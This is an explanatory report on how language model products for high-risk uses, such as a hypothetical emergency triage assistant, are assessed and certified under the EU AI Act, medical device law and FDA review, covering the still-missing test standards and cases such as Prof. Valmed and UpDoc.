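# Certifying language model products for high-risk uses: the testing and verification procedures still needed

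## What certification is and how a language model product would enter it

Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, an organisation or a person meets specified requirements. It is one form of conformity assessment, the general term for showing that something meets the requirements set for it. Many lifts, pressure vessels and medical implants need certification before they can be sold in the European Union. Assessors of pressure vessels have settled methods for measuring the wall, deciding how much pressure to apply and judging what counts as a leak. Many of the corresponding methods for products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do not exist or have not been standardised. Companies are already offering these products to hospitals, employers and public offices.

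A language model product consists of a large language model and its prompts, data sources, tools, filters and user interface. The underlying general-purpose model, called the foundation model, often comes from another company, which also decides when to update it.

One hypothetical product is a triage assistant for emergency departments. A nurse types a short note with the patient's age, complaint, pulse, blood pressure and history. The assistant proposes a category on a five-step scale from "immediate" to "non-urgent", with a sentence or two of reasons, and the nurse accepts or changes it. The critical failure is under-triage, in which a patient who needs urgent care is placed in a non-urgent category. A 58-year-old woman whose heart attack presents as nausea and an aching jaw may then wait for hours behind patients with sprained ankles. Errors in the other direction waste staff time and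 lengthen the queue, which is usually less harmful to any one patient.

### Requirements, activities and decisions

An assessment begins with a requirement. For the triage assistant, it might be that no more than a stated share of urgent patients end up in a non-urgent category. The assessment also needs an object, the thing being assessed, which can be the whole assistant, the collection of notes it draws on, the nurse's screen, or the company that makes the assistant. Some activity then produces evidence, and somebody decides whether the evidence is enough to show that the object meets the requirement.

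Testing means determining a characteristic by a fixed procedure. For example, a laboratory feeds a set of emergency notes to the assistant and counts the under-triaged cases. An inspector relies more on professional judgement, reading the design documents or comparing a dataset with the requirements. An auditor examines the organisation, for example checking whether the manufacturer investigates complaints as its own procedures prescribe. Validation here means checking a claim about an intended use, such as the claim that the assistant suits adult patients in departments where a trained nurse reviews every proposal.

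Software developers also use the terms "testing" and "validation" for the checks they run while building a model. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes, distinguishes these checks from conformity assessment. A developer may use any method that helps improve the product, but a conformity assessment method has to give comparable results across different assessment bodies and products. Standards organisations must therefore agree on the method, and somebody must validate the method itself.

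Certification draws on several of these activities and ends in a decision. A test report records what one version of a product did on one set of inputs. The issuer of a certificate has reviewed all the evidence against all the requirements of a certification scheme, and answers for the conclusion that the product conforms. A scheme is the set of rules that fixes the requirements, tests, decision rules and follow-up checks for a type of product. The ISO/IEC 17000 family of international standards governs the whole field, with a separate standard for the bodies that carry out each activity. Applied to the triage assistant, the matching that Kuch and Kirmes propose looks like this:

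| Object | Activity | Standard for the body that performs it |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer's organisation | Audit | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI management systems |
| The collection of emergency notes | Inspection, testing | ISO/IEC 17020, ISO/IEC 17025 |
| The language model | Inspection, validation, testing | ISO/IEC 17020, ISO/IEC 17029, ISO/IEC 17025 |
| The software and screen the nurse uses | Inspection, testing | ISO/IEC 17020, ISO/IEC 17025 |
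| The whole assistant | Certification, with surveillance afterwards | ISO/IEC 17065 |

A manufacturer that tests its own assistant makes a first-party assessment. A hospital group that tests the assistant before buying it makes a second-party assessment, since it has a user's interest in the outcome. Only an independent body can make a third-party assessment. ISO/IEC 17000 uses the word "certification" only for third-party assessments, so under its definition a manufacturer cannot certify its own product.

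Certificates also differ in what they cover. A certificate under the standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's AI management system, which is how the company plans, supervises and corrects its AI work, while a product certificate covers the product itself. Kuch and Kirmes argue that management-system certification is the only trust anchor available for complex "black-box" models, because nobody can yet predict their behaviour well enough. That may be a fair description of the present shortage of methods, but a hospital cannot learn from a certificate for the manufacturer's management system how often the assistant under-triages.

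Accreditation is the level above certification, where a national accreditation body confirms that a laboratory or certification body is competent and impartial. The accreditation body does not examine the products. Mutual recognition between countries depends on accreditation, because a certificate from an accredited body abroad is worth accepting only if that body follows the same rules.

Kuch and Kirmes conclude that the general framework is sufficient for AI and needs no new standards at the level of the ISO/IEC 17000 family. They work at the German Accreditation Body, which runs part of that framework, so their confidence in it is to be expected. At a more specific level, they find that AI still lacks certification schemes for particular sectors and technologies, as well as measurands, which are precisely defined quantities for a test to measure. There is no agreed measurand or threshold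 for bias in a dataset or for the robustness of a model, and laboratories may also need shared reference datasets.

### What a language model changes for an assessor

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, appends it and repeats the process. The usual conversion gives token *i* the probability

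p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

where the sum runs over all tokens *j*. The manufacturer can often set *T*, the temperature. A low value concentrates the draw on the highest-scoring tokens and a high value spreads it out. Even when the software always takes the top token, tiny numerical differences between runs on shared hardware can tip a close call.

The same note can therefore produce different proposals from one run to the next. Suppose the assistant recognises a heart-attack note as urgent in 19 runs out of 20. A tester who runs it once will most likely record a pass, yet one in twenty patients with that note will still go to the back of the queue. The tester needs to estimate the probability of a correct proposal, both for each note and across notes.

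The answer also comes as free text. "Category 4, but reassess at once if the pain returns" contains a category and a hedge, and the reasons that follow may be wrong even when the category is right. A person or program has to turn that sentence into a score. The input is equally open-ended. A tester can step a thermostat through its whole temperature range, but nobody can list every note that nurses might type, with abbreviations, misspellings, or half a letter from the family doctor pasted in.

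The manufacturer surrounds the model with other parts that shape the answer. A prompt gives the model standing instructions, for example to choose the more urgent category when in doubt. In retrieval, the software looks up documents, such as the hospital's triage protocol, and adds passages from them to the prompt. Tools are programs the model can call, for example to fetch earlier laboratory results. The proposals can change when someone edits one sentence of the prompt or one page of the protocol, or when the supplier updates the foundation model. A test result therefore applies only to the configuration tested, which is the exact combination of model version, settings, prompts, data sources, tools and filters.

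### The routes in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires conformity assessment only for high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. A system is also high-risk under Article 6(2) if it serves one of the uses in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. An Annex III system is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it does a narrow procedural task without materially influencing a decision. The provider, meaning the company that sells the system under its own name, decides whether the exemption applies and must document that decision.

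Most high-risk language model products outside regulated goods follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It applies to every Annex III area except biometrics, so it covers programs that rank job applicants from their CVs, programs that mark school essays, and assistants that help public offices decide on benefit claims. Spain's AI supervision agency reproduces the steps in a guide for companies (AESIA, 2025). The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act. It examines its technical documentation against the requirements for high-risk systems, and checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product after sale agree with that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking.

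No outside body has to see any of this before the product goes on sale, so the law requires no certificate for most Annex III uses. A provider may buy one voluntarily, and an authority may investigate later. The Commission can extend third-party assessment to these uses after weighing how well internal control works and whether there is enough capacity among notified bodies, the assessment bodies that EU countries designate for legally required third-party work.

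Under Annex VII, the notified body audits the quality management system, assesses the technical documentation, and returns for surveillance, with further tests of the AI system where needed. Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric ones are subject to this procedure. Few language model products are biometric systems, though one that infers callers' emotions from their voices could be. A biometric provider may choose internal control instead if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European standards requested by the Commission that give a presumption of compliance once the Official Journal lists them. These standards are late, and without them the provider must go to a notified body.

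The third route is for products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. The provider follows the sectoral law's assessment procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped these procedures law by law in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. Most sectoral laws draw on a common set of eight modules, from A, in which the manufacturer does its own assessment, to H, in which a notified body audits the manufacturer's full quality assurance. The medical device laws have their own procedures.

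Jacobs and colleagues make two objections to this arrangement. The first is that an AI product counts as high-risk under Article 6(1) only if an older law requires a third-party assessment, and most of those laws were not written with AI in mind. For example, most custom-made medical devices don't need a notified body even when an error could kill, so the high-risk rules don't apply to the AI inside them unless it falls under Annex III.

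The other objection is that a procedure for physical goods may leave out half of the checks needed for software whose behaviour is hard to predict. Under some combinations of modules, nobody audited the manufacturer's quality management. The Commission's plan for amending the Act would have added that audit but dropped the mandatory check of technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would have created the opposite gap, because under module H an assessor could then approve the organisation without examining the AI system.

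The final version of the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, keeps both. The assessment of a high-risk product under Section A now includes the quality management system and its surveillance as well as the technical documentation and, where needed, tests. This formally resolves the second objection but not the first.

Machinery no longer follows this route because the Omnibus moves it to Section B of Annex I, where the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those requirements would cover a language model that takes part in a safety function of an industrial robot.

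The European Union also postponed the high-risk rules, citing delays in standards and in setting up national authorities. The rules apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

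In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration, rather than a certifier, would review the manufacturer's submission for a medical product of this kind and decide whether it could be sold. Most devices the agency reviews receive clearance, which requires a finding that the device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. Novel or riskier devices go through other procedures. In the EU, the manufacturer picks and pays a certifier, called a notified body. Jacobs and colleagues note that legal scholars have criticized this arrangement. It also makes standard methods more pressing, because dozens of competing certifiers need rules that would lead any two of them to the same result, whereas a single agency can judge each submission on its merits and build up its own practice.

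### The route of the triage assistant

Annex III covers the triage of emergency patients. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that triage systems "may qualify", as quoted by RAPS in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement, such as the nurse's, has no effect on classification under the draft because it does not change what a system is for. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, reads the draft as making a whole system high-risk once one module serves a listed use, so placing the triage function in a larger product would not avoid the classification.

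The assistant would almost certainly be a medical device as well, because it informs clinical decisions about individual patients. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III by rising risk, and its Rule 11 covers software. The law firm Gleiss Lutz observes that the current wording leaves virtually no medical software in class I, the only class in which most manufacturers don't need a notified body. Software goes into class III if the decisions it informs may cause death or irreversible harm. A missed heart attack fits that description well, though a manufacturer might argue for a lower class on the basis that a nurse reviews every proposal. All three higher classes require a notified body, and the class affects how deeply that body examines the device.

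The triage assistant is therefore high-risk on two grounds, and until 2026 the Act was unclear about which procedure applied in such cases. Under the Omnibus, a product covered by both Section A of Annex I and Annex III follows the sectoral procedure. A notified body for medical devices would assess the triage assistant and check the AI Act's requirements in the same process. Its maker thus needs an outside certificate, whereas the company that ranks CVs can assess itself.

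The notified body must also be competent to assess the assistant. The Omnibus introduces codes for the kinds of AI system a body may assess, and the assistant would require both AIP 0111, for medical devices, and AIH 0301, for generative AI. Bodies already designated under the medical device rules may begin without the new designation if an authority has checked certain of their qualifications, but they must apply for it by 28 January 2028. The new timetable has no special rule for a product on both lists. Read literally, it would apply to the assistant from the earlier date, 2 December 2027, so a cautious manufacturer would plan for that date.

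The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 16 December 2025, would revise the medical device rules and could change part of this route. RAPS reports in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* that the committee has largely kept the proposal. The member states adopted their joint position on 8 December 2026, and *Medizinprodukte* (2026), a statement from TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, warns that it would mean fewer independent checks and weaker safety requirements for AI. The current route still applies because Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a common text.

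Commentators disagree about how the proposal would change Rule 11. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) predicts that some software will drop into a class that needs no notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* describes the change as modest and predicts that almost all medical software will stay in class IIa or above. The dispute hardly matters for the triage assistant, because software whose error can leave a heart attack untreated is unlikely to fall into the lowest class on either reading.

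The larger change would move medical devices from Section A to Section B, as has already happened with machinery. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the AI Act's high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to medical devices unless a later Commission act made them apply. Unlike most medical software, the triage assistant is also listed in Annex III, and the rule that sends products on both lists to the sectoral procedure covers only Section A. After the move, the amended Act could be read to mean that Annex III governs, so the manufacturer must check the AI Act's requirements itself, by internal control, alongside the notified body's assessment of the medical device. It could also be read to mean that the exemption for Section B prevails, so those requirements do not apply until the Commission restores them. A notified body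 would very probably still examine the assistant as a medical device, but the AI Act would no longer oblige it to examine the AI requirements.

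## The legal requirements and the missing test standards

The manufacturer or notified body checking the triage assistant against the AI Act has to work from Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for high-risk systems and contain almost no numbers. EU product law usually sets broad "essential requirements", which harmonised standards translate into technical specifications, as the European Commission explains on its page about AI standards. For AI, most of those specifications do not exist yet.

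### What Articles 9 to 15 leave open

Under Article 9, the provider must run a risk management system and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" it has defined beforehand. The manufacturer of the triage assistant must therefore set a limit for under-triage before testing. It can choose 1% or 10%, as long as it can argue that the figure suits the intended purpose.

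Article 10 requires datasets to be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Nobody has specified how many notes about patients over 80 a representative set of emergency notes needs. The provider must also look for biases, but the article doesn't define how large a difference between groups counts as a bias. A manufacturer that buys its foundation model from another company can't show an assessor the data used to train it, and it is unclear how much of that data the manufacturer is responsible for.

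Article 11 requires the provider to keep technical documentation, including test results, and Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. An assessor investigating a missed heart attack would want the nurse's note, the model version, the prompt, the retrieved passages, the system's proposal and any change the nurse made. But a manufacturer could argue that a log with only the time and the category meets Article 12.

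Article 13 requires that the hospital's staff be able to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that somebody be able to oversee the system effectively while staying aware of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine too readily. If nurses caught half of the assistant's wrong proposals, an assessor could not tell from the Act whether that was effective oversight.

Article 15 comes closest to requiring a performance test. It requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the product's life. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults, and cybersecurity means resisting attempts to manipulate the system. The provider chooses its own accuracy levels and metrics and must declare them in the instructions for use. The legislators evidently knew that benchmarks and measurement methods were missing, because the same article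 directs the Commission to encourage their development.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines "accuracy" broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for. The Commission warns against confusing this with statistical accuracy, the share of correct answers, which is only one possible metric.

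### Making one requirement testable

A laboratory can test a requirement only after someone has specified what to measure, which test method and reference data to use, and what result counts as a pass. One such requirement might set a maximum share of urgent patients who may be put in a non-urgent category.

Article 15 leaves room for several measures of accuracy. Suppose a test of a triage assistant covers 1,000 patients, of whom 100 need urgent care. The assistant places 8 of those 100 in a non-urgent category and makes 32 less serious errors. Its manufacturer can truthfully declare an accuracy of 96%, an under-triage rate of 0.8% of all patients, or an under-triage rate of 8% of urgent patients. A hospital most needs the last figure, but nothing in Article 15 rules out declaring one of the others instead.

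A better definition would be the probability that the assistant, in the configuration on sale, proposes category 4 or 5 in a single run for an adult who belongs in category 1 or 2. "In a single run" stops the tester from asking several times and keeping the best answer. "Proposes" means the test counts the assistant's output before the nurse corrects it. A test of the assistant and the nurse together would need its own measurand. The definition also leaves out category 3, a choice that doctors should make rather than laboratory staff.

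The test method must then specify how the laboratory selects the notes, how many times it runs each one and with which settings. It must also define how to score an answer that names two categories without choosing one, or that names none. If the method is good enough, a second laboratory that follows it will get the same result within a stated margin.

Reference data are notes for which somebody has established the correct category. The correct category could be the one a nurse assigned at the time, the consensus of an expert panel, or one derived from what later happened to the patient. This choice can change the test result. For example, a nurse may have put the 58-year-old woman with nausea and an aching jaw in category 4, while her hospital record shows a heart attack. A laboratory that treats the nurse's category as correct will count the same mistake by the assistant as a success.

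The fourth element is the acceptance criterion, for example an under-triage rate of at most 2%, with a rule for handling statistical uncertainty. The limit could be based on what experienced nurses achieve on the same notes without the assistant, or on an explicit judgement about how much harm is tolerable. No harmonised standard supplies any of the four elements for triage.

### The state of the harmonised standards

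The Commission has formally asked CEN and CENELEC for most of what is missing. These two European standards organisations write the AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The request covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, and requires the standards to include testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable. It replaced a 2023 request after the two organisations had reported significant delays. The new deadline was 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after the date of the new request, and the organisations missed it too.

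The committee shows a draft standard to the Commission, and national standards bodies then vote and comment on it in an "enquiry". The committee revises and publishes the standard, and the Commission reviews it again before listing it in the Official Journal. Listing shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts a product that follows the standard has to show that the product breaks the law.

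Only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed this process. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft failed its enquiry vote in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the revised standard on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission listed it.

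EN 18286 changes rather little for an assessor of products, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The standard sets requirements for the organisation that provides an AI system, and it supports Article 17, which lies outside the product requirements of Articles 9 to 15. An audit against it can show that the manufacturer of the triage assistant has procedures for design, testing, documentation and complaints, and that its staff follow them. But two manufacturers could both pass, one with a limit of 1% for under-triage and the other with a limit of 8%. The audit would show that each had tested against its own limit, but not how often either product fails or which limit is right.

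The goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the older international standard for AI management systems, do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the European Commission asked for a new standard.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the other standards as still in development in July 2026. More detail is in CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*, the German standards institute DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and iTeh Standards' catalogue entries *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

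| Subject | Standard | Latest stage found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | CEN |
| Quality of datasets (Article 10) | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |
| Bias (Article 10) | prEN 18283 | Working draft, March 2026 | CEN-CENELEC |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
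| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Draft dated January 2027 | DIN |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry until 7 October 2026 | DIN |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | Project begun 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | Project begun 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
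| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 | Portail Qualité |

Article 11 has no row because the Commission did not request a separate standard for technical documentation. The other standards, especially the one on quality management, have to cover it.

Standards for accuracy and robustness, the two subjects that matter most for testing, are among the furthest behind. In February 2026 the prEN 18229 series still had two parts, the second covering both accuracy and robustness, and ETUC expected the working group's final version to go to the Commission at about that time. The committee has since divided the series into five parts and started new projects for accuracy and robustness. DIN lists no draft for either, though the working group can presumably reuse much of its earlier text. DIN still sells Part 2 under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness",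 although the summary describes a standard on transparency. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry by the EU-funded standards initiative StandICT.eu, has the new title.

Little time remains to list the accuracy standard before 2 December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex III uses. EN 18286 took eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to its listing. If the accuracy standard takes as long, its enquiry must close by about mid-March 2027.

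Some international projects are more relevant to language models. ISO/IEC 23282, still in development in July 2026, covers methods for evaluating systems that process natural language, including how to choose and interpret metrics. ETUC also reports a newly approved project, ISO/IEC 26200, to define testing methods and performance criteria for large language models in fields such as healthcare and finance. Another proposal, ISO/IEC 26582, would set requirements for assessing whether an AI system functions correctly. These projects are the most promising sources of a general test method, but they would give no presumption of compliance in the EU unless CEN and CENELEC adopted them and the Commission then listed them.

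### The postponement

The Act's general date of application, which covered most of the high-risk rules, was 2 August 2026. On that day EN 18286 was three weeks old and not yet in the Official Journal, and the other standards were still drafts or had not reached that stage. Providers would have had to work out for themselves what "appropriate" meant, and authorities in 27 countries could have disagreed with their interpretations in different ways.

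The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules because the standards and guidance were late. In its preamble, the European Union writes that these delays made compliance a heavier burden on companies than it had expected. In the full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it adds that the delays put the rules themselves at risk and would have raised the cost of applying them beyond what keeping the original date could justify.

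The *Digital Omnibus on AI* is officially dated 8 July 2026 (European Parliament and Council, 2026), but sources differ on when the EU adopted it because several steps could count as adoption. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, in wording that corresponds to the final act (European Parliament, 2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

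The new dates are fixed, so if the accuracy standard is late again, the rules will apply without it, and each provider will have to justify its own metrics and limits. The Omnibus also lets the Commission exempt products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, from individual requirements in Articles 9 to 15 where the sectoral law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases. Until then, the manufacturer of the triage assistant can't be sure which of the seven articles will apply in full.

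### Who could set the limits

The first finished standard concerns the organisation, which is consistent with Kuch and Kirmes's view that the gap is in the technical content rather than the assessment procedures. They point out that certifiers already handle complex products that combine hardware and software, including medical electronics.

They consider direct assessment reasonably reliable for AI whose workings people can follow, such as a system of written rules. For deep neural networks, such as those in language models, they think only indirect assessment is possible at present, through the manufacturer's management system and continued monitoring. They also find no scientific basis for deciding when such a network conforms.

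They propose closing the gap in two steps. Experts in the standards committees first define the technical requirement, for example what "high quality data" means. The experts then decide what assessors need to check it, which might be a measurand for testing laboratories or a procedure for producing reference data. For the triage assistant, emergency doctors, nurses and statisticians would define under-triage before anybody builds a test set.

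A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that standards will ever contain the limits. Annex III alone covers job applications, school essays, benefit claims and emergency patients. An error rate that is harmless in one of these uses may lead to deaths in another, so a single limit for all of them would be either meaningless or far too strict. The Commission partly concedes this in its request, noting that standards cannot always consider each intended purpose and so should at least offer a range of technical solutions for the manufacturer to choose from. For accuracy, the Commission has providers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels.

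This is a good objection to general standards, and the accuracy standard will be general. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes Part 4 as "not specific to any particular sector". The objection is much weaker against Kuch and Kirmes, who want schemes for particular sectors and technologies. A scheme for emergency triage in adults would need only a few limits, and its writers could compare them with the performance of nurses. The request also permits specifications for particular sectors and, where justified, metrics and levels of accuracy for particular kinds of system.

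The general standard could specify how to define a measurand, draw a sample and report uncertainty, and the sector scheme could add the reference data and the limit. It is unclear who would write the triage scheme and with what authority. A private certifier could already write one, but following it would create no presumption of compliance, and a competitor could offer a laxer one.

The Omnibus calls for joint standards that would serve both the AI Act and the sectoral laws. According to EUR-Lex, these are to build on harmonised standards already in the Official Journal. A joint standard for medical AI that included accuracy would therefore have to wait for the general accuracy standard. An official limit for under-triage seems unlikely to exist when the high-risk rules begin to apply.

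### A trial with the Fraunhofer catalogue

Companies that want to start now can use a private catalogue. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) tried to certify their own system with the AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire on six subjects, and they applied two, reliability and fairness. Their system was a small image classifier, not a language model. It recognises anger, fear, calm and surprise in the faces of people watching an interactive film, which changes with their mood. Emotion recognition is a high-risk use under Annex III.

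The first version got about 54% of the validation images right, but closer testing showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, compared with 25% for guessing among four emotions. Autischer and colleagues also had no information on the age, sex or ethnicity of the people in the images, so they could not examine fairness. They added data and labels and built a larger model, which reached an accuracy of 68.19% and a confidence of 78.7%. They concluded that it met the catalogue's criteria for both subjects.

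The work improved the system and showed that tests can find faults that a document review misses. But the certification had no agreed limits to apply. The model passed on accuracy because the minimum was 60%, and the paper gives no reason for that number. A minimum of 70% would have been no harder to defend, and the model would have failed.

The choice of what to measure is also open to question. Autischer and colleagues treat the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability. But if the two figures cover the same images, the new model's confidence is about ten points higher than its accuracy. In a triage assistant, such overconfidence could be worse than underconfidence.

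On fairness, the largest gap between ethnic groups was 7.85 percentage points, which they considered acceptable. For people aged 70 and over, accuracy was only 45.61%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. They did not fix this gap because they found no further data and older people are not the film's main audience, but they acknowledge that other uses would require a solution before certification. That may be sensible for an art installation, but emergency departments see many patients over 70, and a triage assistant with such a gap should not pass on fairness under any scheme.

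Autischer and colleagues recommend the catalogue as preparation and do not claim that it amounts to legal compliance. It is not a harmonised standard, and filling it in does not replace the conformity assessment that the Act prescribes.

### The position in the United States

The United States has no agreed test standard for these products either. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper that suggests possible tests and asks for comments. The paper is not guidance, which does not normally bind manufacturers even when final, but does set out the agency's current thinking, so a company can plan a submission around it. A company can rely less on the discussion paper, because the FDA may change or drop any idea in it after reading the comments. If the manufacturer of the triage assistant ran every test in the paper, it would have useful evidence to submit,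 but no assurance that the FDA would accept the tests or consider the results good enough.

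## What existing approvals and certificates attest

Several language model products have passed a formal assessment, although there are no agreed test standards for them. The evidence behind those decisions is only partly public. The FDA publishes a summary of each clearance, but notified bodies rarely publish their assessments, so most of what outsiders know about European products comes from the manufacturers and their advisers.

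### Prof. Valmed

Prof. Valmed is a chatbot that answers medical professionals' questions by recommending diagnoses or treatments and listing its sources. A notified body certified it as a class IIb medical device, according to *Medical co-pilot* (2025), a press release from VDE, the German technology association that advised the chatbot's manufacturer. heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device* describes ventilators and infusion pumps as typical of that class.

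The product retrieves its material from a closed collection instead of relying on what the model learned in training. Hardian Health's *World's First Regulatory Clearance for a Large Language Model Medical Device*, a consultancy's account of a webinar with the founders, puts the collection at 2.5 million documents, including guidelines and handbooks. The company also connected the product to PubMed and Cochrane, two databases of medical research. OpenAI's GPT-4, the foundation model, searches this material and summarises the results. Doctors can check answers more easily because they can open the source. But a model can still summarise a sound guideline badly, for example by dropping the sentence that excludes patients with kidney failure.

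The notified body was MDC, and the process took 18 months. Vera Rödel, the chief executive, recalled: "We had to convince them that this process makes sense". In other words, the manufacturer devised the evaluation method and the assessor had to decide whether to accept it. The evaluation had three phases:

- The company put hundreds of questions to the product several times each, to see whether the answers stayed consistent.
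- It compared the product with board-certified specialists from several fields.
- Medical professionals with different backgrounds, from general practitioners to specialists, tried it under realistic conditions.

The company used about 900 questions and reported a "safety index" of 0.26. Hardian Health takes this to mean that following the product's advice directly would carry a very low risk of harm, but doesn't explain the scale. The figure would be reassuring if it were an average harm rating on a scale from 0 to 10, but alarming if it were the share of answers that were harmful. A hospital can't use it to calculate the probability of a harmful answer, and doesn't know what result would have counted as a failure. The consistency test is also limited, because a product can give the same wrong answer every time.

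None of these accounts mentions a test that MDC ran itself. The AI Quality & Testing Hub, a company founded by VDE and the state of Hesse, developed the software for Prof. Valmed and tested it, so its tests are first-party evidence. MDC would have reviewed them with the rest of the documentation.

MDC also accepted a foundation model whose training neither it nor the manufacturer could inspect. The manufacturer declared GPT-4 as "software of unknown provenance", a category that medical software engineers have long used for bought-in components without adequate development records. The manufacturer must control the risks through measures outside the component. This is a practical way to handle a manufacturer's limited knowledge of its supplier's training data, though another notified body might not accept it.

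According to Hardian Health, clinics, hospitals and drug companies use the product mainly for medical education and information. Those uses are less risky than choosing a treatment, so a good record in them would be weak evidence that the product is safe for its full certified purpose.

### UpDoc

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 under the number K253281, less than three months after receiving the submission.

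A clinician sets up a treatment plan in a web portal, choosing the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, doses taken and symptoms by typing, in a chat or by voice. The app replies with the next insulin dose or, if the plan calls for it, tells the patient to eat something sweet, contact the clinician or seek medical help.

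FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* divides the cloud software into a Conversation Service, also called the UpDoc Agent, and a Clinical Service. The FDA doesn't say which service computes the dose, but it states that the software computes doses from the clinician's settings, and it requires the dosing logic to stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose. The Clinical Service therefore almost certainly computes the dose, while the Conversation Service talks to the patient.

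To be cleared, UpDoc had to be substantially equivalent to an earlier product, called its predicate. The predicate was the d-Nav System, an insulin calculator made by Hygieia. The comparison below comes from UpDoc's own summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter.

| | UpDoc | d-Nav |
|---|---|---|
| How patients enter data | Keypad, chat or voice | Keypad |
| Symptoms | Patients can report them, and they can change the dose or lock the app | Not among the inputs |
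| Limit on one dose adjustment | Set by the clinician; 20% up or down by default | 20% up or down, with increases of up to 30% in some plans |
| Time between increases | 3 to 10 days, set by the clinician | At least a week |

The predicate has no conversational interface, so its record of safe use cannot show how well UpDoc understands patients. The company reported software, cybersecurity and human factors tests. In the human factors tests, patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The FDA concluded that users could operate the app without dangerous errors, but its summary doesn't give the number of participants or errors. UpDoc's summary states that "No clinical testing was performed", and the FDA marks clinical studies and non-clinical performance as "Not applicable".

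The FDA's documents never mention a language model, so they contain no measured error rate for one. The company announced in June 2026 that the product uses patient-facing language models, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). On the day of the announcement, the regulatory consultancy Innolitics could not tell whether it concerned the December clearance or a newer one (*First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, 2026). Steptoe's law firm newsletter, *The Weekly Inference*, treats the announced clearance and the December clearance as the same. Press reports from 2024 named GPT-4 and models from Google, but the FDA's public documents do not identify the model, version or prompts in the cleared product.

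This gap matters even if the calculator is flawless. Suppose a patient says "one-eighteen" and the Conversation Service records a glucose reading of 180. If the target range is 80 to 130, the patient needs no change in dose, but the Clinical Service would correctly calculate an increase in insulin from the wrong reading. The limit on adjustments would reduce the harm, and asking the patient to confirm the number would prevent much of it.

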